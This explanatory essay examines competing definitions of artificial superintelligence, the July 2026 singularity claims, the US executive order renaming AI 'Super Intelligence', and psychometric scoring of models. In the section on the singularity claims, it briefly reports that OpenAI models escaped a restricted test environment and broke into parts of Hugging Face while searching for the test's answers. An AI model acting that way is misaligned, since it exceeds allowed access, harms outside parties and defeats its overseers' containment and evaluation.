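# Artificial Superintelligence: What Would Count as It, and Is It Inevitable or Impossible?

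## Why does it matter what counts as artificial superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, according to the CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Good expected such a machine to design a better version of itself, which would design a better one again, in a loop too fast for people to follow. In a 1993 essay, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge examined what such a loop might lead to. He used an older term, "the singularity", for the point after which people can no longer predict or control where technology goes.

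Nobody has built an ASI on any strict reading of the term. Some researchers think larger versions of present systems will become ASI. Others think ASI cannot exist, or that the idea is muddled.

### The singularity claims of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* discusses both remarks alongside a security incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models had escaped their restricted environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for the test's answers. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to incidents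 like this one and to AI systems that had solved open problems in mathematics.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, called the claim "laughable". Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

This disagreement is mostly about definitions rather than facts. Musk justified his claim in a further post on 31 July by saying that AI had already overtaken people in many respects, as IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) reported in Chinese. Marcus places the singularity a step beyond a machine that can do anything an expert can do, and he and the researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten hard tasks to test for that lesser stage. If a model proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but couldn't write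 a decent screenplay, Musk and Marcus could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it qualified.

Crowcroft uses another standard: whether AI systems now do most of the work of improving AI. He thinks this is "slowly arriving", though he adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age. He also blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad network security, arguing that a competent team would have sealed the test environment. That explains how the models got out, but it doesn't show how capable they were once outside. His remark that the logs showed "script kiddie automation", meaning the routine use of ready-made attack tools, is more relevant to their capability.

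Altman's position is milder than the headline version. He told the podcast that AI could already automate about 30 to 40 percent of the work people do. In a 2025 essay, he had described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Khaleej Times, in *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), cautioned readers not to take the podcast remark as an announcement of human-level AI.

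Other executives add to the confusion. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, yet *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills". Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant, and judging by the public record, he has a point.

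### What the systems are

The systems in dispute are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A model can lose that label within a year as more capable ones are released.

Most frontier models begin as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers run huge amounts of text through the network in small fragments. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. To make it useful, developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and tasks that a computer can grade.

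In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed after training. The model can use its notes or the current conversation, but it does not learn a job over months as an employee does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares the model to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Anyone who counts learning as a cognitive task would see this as a large gap in an otherwise superhuman record.

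Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the first stage of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the model and its data quadruples the number of operations. Researchers train larger models on more data because errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as these quantities grow. That trend doesn't settle whether better prediction will keep leading to ability at every kind of mental work, and much of the argument about whether superintelligence is inevitable depends on that question.

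Before it replies, a reasoning model uses additional computation to generate a long stretch of working, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. Developers train it to do this by setting problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the working that led to correct answers. Up to a point, users can then get more accurate answers by letting the model work for longer, without anyone building a larger one.

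Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions from many subjects. A model's score means little to an outsider without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group matters a great deal because someone with a doctorate in chemistry would fail most of the questions outside chemistry. A model could therefore outscore every individual who took the whole exam and still score lower than a group of specialists, each answering in their own field.

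The choice of baseline can also weaken the case that ASI is near. On the ARC-AGI test, which sets unfamiliar visual puzzles, people score close to 100 percent, while the best model on 24 July 2026 scored 30.2 percent. Live Science contrasted that score with the singularity claims. Such a score covers only the models available at the time, so a critic who rests the case against ASI on it has to keep checking that it is still current.

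Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, sees a deeper problem with the oldest test, Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. He calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" and notes that what it takes to convince people keeps changing.

### AGI, ASI and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds human ability by a wide margin across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is neither, because its ability is limited to chess. Neither definition specifies whether the human for comparison is a median adult or a leading expert, or whether "most" tasks include those that need a body.

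Unlike AGI and ASI, the singularity is a claim about events: how fast technology changes and whether people can foresee or steer the change. The usual story connects the three terms: an AGI takes over AI research, recursive improvement follows (AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems), and ASI results. But any of these steps can fail. An AGI might improve AI research only modestly. Engineers might also build an ASI slowly and expensively, without runaway improvement.

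Shivam argues that recursive self-improvement at least gives a threshold that someone could check, since a system either does it or doesn't. That seems too hopeful. Altman describes a larval form of it and Bostrom its "first stirrings", which both imply that it comes in degrees. If an AI system writes most of the code for its successor while people choose the goals and judge the results, two honest observers can disagree about whether the system is improving itself.

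The feeling of standing at a turning point is also no evidence that 2026 is one. Seth observes that from any point on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat. People on such a curve would therefore have that feeling at every date.

### What it is, and whether it can exist

People usually argue about whether ASI will or can exist without settling what would count as ASI.

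"ASI is inevitable" and "ASI is impossible" are neither true nor false until someone specifies what a machine would have to do to count as ASI. That definition can come first, because a person can define something exactly without knowing whether it is possible. Physicists, for example, can show that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine because they know exactly what one would be.

If ASI only has to outdo people at many mental tasks, existing software already qualifies, but the question is open if it must outdo every expert at every task in which they excel. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, described a much higher bar to CBS News, a mass of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together, and said that this "would certainly count". He presumably meant it as a clear case rather than the minimum, but someone who treats it as the minimum will predict a later date for ASI, or none,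 from the same evidence about the same models.

The disagreement over timing in that article shows the effect. Tegmark said that people are "so close to being outsmarted". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that present systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. These are different criteria, because a system could outsmart people in a particular contest without being competent in every area, as general capability requires. Tegmark and Mitchell also disagree partly about the facts, but nobody can say how much until both use the same criterion.

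Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further and doubt that any criterion exists. In a piece excerpted in The Week, they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since machines far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. If they are right, it makes no sense to place a machine with such a mixed record above or below humanity as a whole. Their objection is weaker against a definition that compares performance task by task. A machine that beat the best person at each task would be ahead however the tasks were weighted. Anyone using this definition must still decide which tasks to include and by how much the machine must win.

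### The word in American law

The choice of meaning also has practical consequences. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers, but does not change statutes or older regulations and places no duty on private parties. For now the new term has exactly the old statutory meaning, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.

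Trump told the United Nations in September that he was renaming AI because the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, as Key4biz's *Trump* reports in Italian. That reason has nothing to do with a threshold of ability. The new name, "super intelligence", has since spread through official language. The Food and Drug Administration adopted it for its public communications on 16 November, and a Commerce Department notice of 27 November uses it for an export programme, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded, a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security whether AI might be to blame. He answered, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", according to the transcript in Hendrix's (2026) *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* Republican politicians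 have been slower to adopt the name. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* cites a Washington Post count in which one in 12 of their posts about AI used it.

So the term "super intelligence" in a federal document now gives no indication of how capable the system is. The order's request for a new definition could matter more. The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose statutory language for "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether this should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress could enact the change, but doing so could change the reach of every law that relies on the present definition. The deadline was 28 November, as IBTimes UK notes in *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, and the order does not specify whether one will.

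On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", without saying for whom. The SEC had announced no such rule by the next day, and there has been no sign of one since. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and would invite a First Amendment challenge. William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC's investment management division, told The Atlantic that he saw no credible legal route. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?*, accepts that the SEC may set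 the vocabulary of its staff's official communications, but argues that no official can set it for companies or the public.

The same administration used other words when it needed to single out powerful systems. An earlier 2026 order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its controls and audits apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models".

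The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, needs the narrow sense for a different reason. Its petition calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, by which it means AI well ahead of every human at nearly all mental work. Under the executive order's definition, the petition would also apply to spam filters and to AI weather forecasting, which Mitchell counts among the technology's clear benefits. Under the meaning Musk used in July, superintelligence already exists, so the petition would be too late to prevent it. The petition makes sense only if nobody has yet built superintelligence and a developer could recognise it before finishing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who said in September that they would introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, face the same drafting problem. If Congress passed the ban and also adopted a broad definition of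 "Super Intelligence", American law would forbid artificial superintelligence while using a nearly identical term for software that most offices already run.

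## What do the main definitions of superintelligence require?

A ban on superintelligence can only work if the law states where superintelligence begins. Anyone who sets that threshold by comparing machines with people has to choose which tasks count, which people the machine must beat, and by how much.

### Six definitions side by side

Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must beat even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin. "All" includes designing machines, which is where Good's argument for runaway improvement starts. CBS News left out "far" when quoting him, and without that word a machine that was only slightly better than everyone would qualify.

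In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the condition on tasks. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", so a machine with one or two weaknesses can still qualify. He doesn't specify in that definition whether "humans" means typical people or the best in each domain. The difference matters because a strong club chess player greatly exceeds typical people at chess but still loses to grandmasters.

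The Future of Life Institute's petition describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The difference matters for tasks such as designing and building an airliner, which nobody can do alone but people together do hundreds of times a year. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set the joint standard, describing systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". Tegmark's example of AIs smarter than all eight billion people also fits the joint reading, but the petition's wording allows either.

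*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on six levels of performance instead of setting one threshold. ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* lists the levels as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one, but only a general system at the top level would be a superintelligence. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a system at the top level outperforms 100 percent of skilled humans, however small the margin.

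The *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, requires an ASI to surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they surpass the median professional.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the highest human standard by requiring an ASI to outperform large groups of experts. The other definitions mostly compare an ASI with individuals.

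| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | What margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | The cleverest individual | "Far" |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans", typical or best | "Greatly" |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | A broad range of non-physical tasks | Every skilled individual | Any lead |
| Future of Life Institute | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans, separately or together | "Significantly" |
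| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best individuals | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time |

The entries in the task column differ more than they first appear to. "Human activity", read literally, includes surgery and plumbing, while a definition limited to cognitive tasks excludes at least the manual part of both. Three of the six entries in the margin column use an adverb instead of a number.

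### Why DeepMind's opponent is the size of a research field

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they want ASI to be a clear step above that. The step is large because they compare ASI with a whole organisation. They chose this comparison because one ASI might consist of millions of copies running at once, as today's chatbots do, and it would then be hard to say whether it is an individual or a team.

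To count as ASI, a machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and learning available in 2010. It should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, while the machine would have one calendar year. On tasks where a large group doesn't help, such as choosing a chess move, the human side can use its best individual or a team of whatever size works best.

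The definition fixes technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. A chemist with modern software and textbooks can do things that an equally clever chemist in 1900 couldn't. If the standard changed with human technology, it would keep rising, and at the extreme no machine could ever meet it, because people could match any ASI by first building one and then asking it. The 2010 limit prevents this, because Genewein and colleagues judge that even a group this large could not build an ASI within its ten years.

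Their judgement has some historical support. AI researchers worked from 2010 to 2020 with chips that improved every year, and by the end had built GPT-3, a text generator well short of human level at most work. The group in the definition would be larger and better organised, but would have only the chips of 2010.

A fixed date becomes a problem as human tools improve, because a machine could meet the 2010 standard and still lose to a present-day team with its own AI models. This hardly matters for tracking technical progress. But if the worry is that people will lose control of the machine, the relevant opponents are today's people with today's tools, and a machine could qualify as ASI too early.

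Nobody can run the comparison either. Testing just one of the virtually all tasks covered would mean finding 20,000 experts, removing everything they had learned since 2010 and waiting ten years. The nearest real evidence would be a machine that solved, within a year, problems that a large research field had worked on throughout the 2010s without success. Those problems would still be a biased sample, because people had already failed to solve them.

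Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence": a system is an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. This standard is harder to meet than outperforming people. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a program with a person's help could still beat a program playing alone.

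They set this definition aside for two reasons. It might require far more than their own, because people may be able to improve on an AI system's work long after the system has surpassed every human organisation. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that an ASI would make humans obsolete. Even when people can no longer improve an ASI's reasoning, someone still has to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

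The second reason is really an objection to the name. The first is more serious, but a tester could try the rejected definition, unlike the paper's own bar. The tester would give the machine the same set of problems twice, once alone and once with a team of experts to help, and compare the results. Both sides of that comparison would exist, though equal scores wouldn't prove much if both were perfect, since the problems might have been too easy, or if the experts had no idea how to work with the machine.

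A machine that equals experts across a broad set of tasks but does not surpass them would fall between AGI and ASI as the paper defines them. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't name it. AI Futures Project calls a similar machine a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" and ranks it below ASI.

Definitions of AGI vary just as widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "AGI" for the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts, and puts superintelligence beyond that. A machine could therefore count as AGI by that definition and be close to ASI by the DeepMind paper's. Defining superintelligence as "more capable than AGI" doesn't help unless the speaker says which definition of AGI they are using.

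### How large is a large lead?

"Twice the gap" sounds exact, but a gap in ability has no obvious unit. AI Futures Project measures it in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread, and does so in steps. The forecasters find what share of trained people the machine would outperform at a task. They convert that percentage into a distance above the median, on the assumption that ability follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The machine meets the margin at that task when its distance above the best human equals twice the best human's distance above the median:

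machine − best human = 2 × (best human − median)

Suppose the best human at some task is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level reached by about one trained person in 30,000. The machine then has to be 8 standard deviations above that person, or 12 above the median. In a normal distribution, a value that high occurs less than once in 10³² draws, and only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

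The AI Futures Project deals with this by imagining an endless supply of people from parallel Earths. That is acceptable in a forecasting model, where the number only has to mark a point on a curve. But it fails as a test, because no observation of real people shows the curve's shape that far out, and the answer depends on the shape assumed.

The "median professional" is also partly hypothetical. It means the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. Real professions differ in size and selectivity, so using their actual medians would set a different bar in each. In a small, selective profession, the median member might be nearly as good as the best, and an ASI could easily exceed the best by twice that small gap. The project also gives a practical version of its definition. An ASI placed in the present day, with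 a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of American remote jobs at the required level of quality.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to replace the adverbs with a statistical test. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev had ranked civilisations by how much energy they use, and Chojecki ranks AI systems by how much they can do unaided, with superintelligence at the top. He sorts tasks into families, such as coding or web research, and scores each answer from 0 to 1. For each family, he compares the machine with a group of human experts, or with the best existing software, under the same conditions:

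margin = average advantage ÷ standard error

standard error = standard deviation of the advantages ÷ √(number of tasks)

The standard error measures how far the average advantage might be off by chance because the test contains only a sample of tasks. Chojecki calls the machine superhuman in a family when the margin reaches a threshold that the testers publish in advance, such as 2, which chance alone would rarely produce.

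Suppose a family has 400 tasks. The experts average 0.80, the machine averages 0.81, and the machine's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. The standard error is 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.005, and the margin is 0.01 ÷ 0.005, or 2, so the machine counts as superhuman with a lead of 0.01. With 40,000 tasks, a lead of 0.001 would be enough.

The rule can also reject a large lead. If a family has only five tasks, the smallest number Chojecki permits, an average advantage of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a margin of about 1.5. This lead fails the rule even though it is twenty times the size of the other one.

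So the rule tests whether a lead is statistically significant, not whether it is large. A developer whose model is barely ahead of the experts could get it classed as superhuman by lengthening the test. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation alone would remove the effect of test length, and the 400-task machine would then score only 0.1. Another remedy is to set a minimum lead beforehand, say 0.1, and require the measured lead to exceed it even after subtracting two standard errors. Somebody would have to defend the choice of 0.1, but anyone defining "far" or "greatly" has to choose a threshold anyway.

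The margin is only one of Chojecki's six conditions for superintelligence. The others concern whether self-improvement is slowing down, how well the system coordinates and predicts, how cheaply it works, how often it adopts new tools, and how far its overall score has risen since it reached AGI. The overall score does depend on how well the system performs, but each of its components has a maximum of 1, and Chojecki suggests that this maximum could be set at the performance of an expert team. Machines slightly better and vastly better than the experts would then get the same score.

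### One invented machine, six verdicts

A hypothetical machine that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others shows how much the choices in a definition matter. Suppose cognitive work divides into 100 equally important families of tasks. In 97 of them, the machine scores 7 standard deviations above the median trained person, while the best living person scores 4 above. In the other three, it does worse than an ordinary adult: judging whether a joke will amuse a particular audience, finding its way around a building from a floor plan, and estimating how long a piece of work will take. On big research problems, it matches a good laboratory of fifty people.

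- Good: not superintelligent. He required all intellectual activities, and the three weak families are enough to disqualify it.
- Bostrom: superintelligent, if 97 families out of 100 are "virtually all" and a lead of 3 standard deviations is "greatly".
- Morris and colleagues: at the top level, since it beats every skilled individual across a broad range of tasks.
- Future of Life Institute: superintelligent if "all humans" means each one separately, but not if it means humanity working together.
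- AI Futures Project: not superintelligent. It is 3 standard deviations above the best human and needs to be 8.
- Genewein and colleagues: not superintelligent. Fifty people are a long way from tens of thousands.

Three definitions clearly exclude the machine, each for a different reason. It fails Good's because it is weak at some tasks, AI Futures Project's because its lead over humans is too small, and the DeepMind paper's because it doesn't outperform a large enough team of people. Fixing its weaknesses in the three families of tasks would satisfy Good's definition, provided its lead counts as "far", but the machine would still fail the other two.

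The definitions that count this machine as superintelligent would also give different results if its lead were smaller. Suppose it only slightly outperforms the best living person in the same 97 families. It stays at Morris's top level, where any lead is enough, but it no longer meets the petition's requirement to "significantly" outperform all humans. Whether it meets Bostrom's definition depends on what he meant by "humans", because it still greatly exceeds typical people but not the best.

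Counting jobs instead of tasks changes the result again. AI Futures Project's practical test uses remote jobs, and one weak ability can prevent a machine from fully automating many of them. If half of all remote jobs involve estimating how long work will take, a machine that can't do this can fully automate at most half of them. It would fail the 95 percent requirement despite leading in 97 percent of task families.

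We know all the facts about this machine because they are invented, yet it still meets some definitions and fails others, so more testing couldn't resolve the difference. A spreadsheet fails every definition in the table and a sufficiently powerful machine would meet them all, but for systems in between, the answer depends on the definition. A system that improves unevenly could stay in that range for years.

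### Judging the definitions themselves

People have already had a dispute of this kind over whether a real system is AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met that definition. A writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence disagreed, as did many others who work on AI risk. The newsletter writer also argued that the field needs clearer milestones in any case.

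Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, built a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It comes from design science, a research method in which the result is a useful tool instead of a tested hypothesis. The framework does not try to find the true definition. It grades how well each definition would serve as a public standard, one that independent evaluators could apply to a system and that interested parties could not easily bend. A definition earns low, partial or high on five criteria:

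- whether competent parties could turn it into a test whose outcome they would agree on;
- whether it requires breadth across different domains that are fixed in advance, or transfer to situations for which nobody prepared the system;
- whether it states clearly if the system must act on its own or may simply respond to prompts;
- whether it specifies the standard for success, including which humans are the comparison;
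- whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, with any changes applying only to later results.

A separate, ungraded audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones argues that a company that writes the definition, picks the test and announces the result gives outsiders no independent reason to accept it, but doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. The framework produces no total score, because a good mark for testability shouldn't cancel out a bad one for vagueness about people.

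Aguilera Briones sorted existing AGI definitions into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and graded one example of each. Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a deliberately strong claim, built from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What counts as the achievement | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable | Does the claim succeed? |
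|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | It can, with a favourable set of tasks |
| Replacing human labour (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| A place on a scale of levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| A full profile of human abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
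| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Aguilera Briones also considered a sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable because people value different abilities. This position sets no threshold, so it can't be used to judge the claim.

The phrase "well-educated adult" can set an easy standard or a demanding one. Someone who counts chosen tasks can compare a model with such an adult on essays, code and exam questions, and conclude that the model meets the standard. *A Definition of AGI* requires the model to match the adult's whole range of abilities, and the systems tested for it in 2025 had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. The arrival claim borrows the adult comparison from this more demanding definition but still counts only chosen tasks. Aguilera Briones doesn't call that combination illegitimate,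 but anyone who uses it ought to say so.

No family of definitions earned a high mark for stability, so none earned high marks on every criterion. The family under which the claim is easiest to establish has the weakest grades in the table, but that doesn't make the stricter definitions true. The last two rows have identical grades, though one measures breadth of ability and the other measures how efficiently a system learns, so the grades can't be used to decide which matters more. A person who cares mainly about jobs could reasonably choose the charter's definition despite its five partial marks.

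Aguilera Briones alone selected, sorted and graded the definitions and ran the demonstration, and describes the result as unvalidated until independent raters have tried it. The verdicts still conflicted under a second grouping, which separated definitions based on output from those based on underlying capacity, but Aguilera Briones designed that grouping too. The verdicts also concern the models of 2024 and 2025. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, for example, solved 24 percent of the private puzzles.

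These weaknesses don't undermine the central argument, because it doesn't depend on the grades. If two definitions count different things, further evidence about a system's abilities may not change either verdict. The six invented verdicts above show this without any scoring.

Aguilera Briones graded definitions of AGI, but the criteria also apply to superintelligence. The clearest gap is autonomy, because the definitions from Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute leave open whether a machine must pursue goals by itself or need only answer when asked. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability. Autonomy matters for a ban because a system that outperforms every expert on request poses different dangers from one that also decides what to work on.

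The most demanding definition in the first table comes from Genewein and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, a company that may one day have to say whether it has built an ASI. Aguilera Briones observes that a company can benefit from either answer, because announcing an ASI helps it raise money and denying one helps it avoid regulation. There is no sign that Genewein and colleagues chose tens of thousands of experts as the threshold to benefit their company, and they explain the choice on technical grounds. But if a law adopted their definition, Google DeepMind could build a machine that outperformed every individual alive at every task and still truthfully report that it had not built a superintelligence.

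## Can tests of human mental abilities show that a machine is superintelligent?

Psychologists have measured and compared people's mental abilities for more than a century, and two research groups have adapted their methods to AI. Both groups wanted to recognise AGI rather than superintelligence. But a machine that far exceeds people at almost every mental task should score highly on tests of ordinary human ability, so the same tests might help to identify one.

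### How psychologists mapped human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory starts from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Researchers give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly scores on each pair of tests correlate, and use a method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain all the correlations.

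Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores have a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Vocabulary and mental rotation (turning a shape in the mind's eye) have a correlation of 0.48, and arithmetic and rotation 0.42. If one general ability accounts for all three figures, each should be the product of two "loadings". A test's loading is its own correlation with the general ability:

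correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation fit the three correlations exactly. Some set of loadings will usually fit any three positive correlations, so a researcher needs a fourth test to check the idea of a single general ability. If a reading test's correlations with arithmetic and rotation imply a loading of 0.75, its correlation with vocabulary should be 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If that correlation is 0.75 instead, vocabulary and reading share something that the general ability doesn't explain. The researcher then adds a verbal ability between the general ability and the individual tests.

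Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results in this way for a 1993 book. The theory that grew out of this work has three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and general ability at the top. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this theory. Psychologists still argue about whether general ability causes good scores or merely summarises them.

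Factor analysis only detects abilities in which people differ. If everyone in a study can remember what they had for breakfast, their scores on that question don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so the analysis won't detect that ability. A list of abilities based on factor analysis can therefore leave out some that all healthy people share, and a machine might lack some of those.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

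*A Definition of AGI*, a paper by 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, turns the CHC map into ten domains worth 10 points each. It divides each domain's points among narrower abilities and adapts tasks from psychologists' tests of people. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
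| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
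| Visual processing | Spot which flat pattern won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Developers have since released more capable models, but in August 2026 the project page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two scores. The paper specifies kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so a person has to grade each model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

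The totals also depend on the choice of domains. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three domains closest to schoolwork, but 28 of the 70 points in the other seven. A framework with more domains like the first three would have put the same model close to AGI in 2025. The researchers weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

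The standard the researchers call a "well-educated adult" is also higher than the phrase suggests. They explain that a score of 100 percent means mastery of every domain tested, not a college degree. A historian who has forgotten calculus loses 2 points, and one who is also tone-deaf loses at least one more.

GPT-5's clearest failure was in storing new long-term memories. This ability is worth 10 points: 4 for associations, such as a new acquaintance's name, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. Neither model earned any. A model's parameters are fixed, so on its own it carries nothing from one conversation into the next.

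Developers work around this by letting the model take in a huge amount of text at once or search stored documents. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and the researchers argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a true long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

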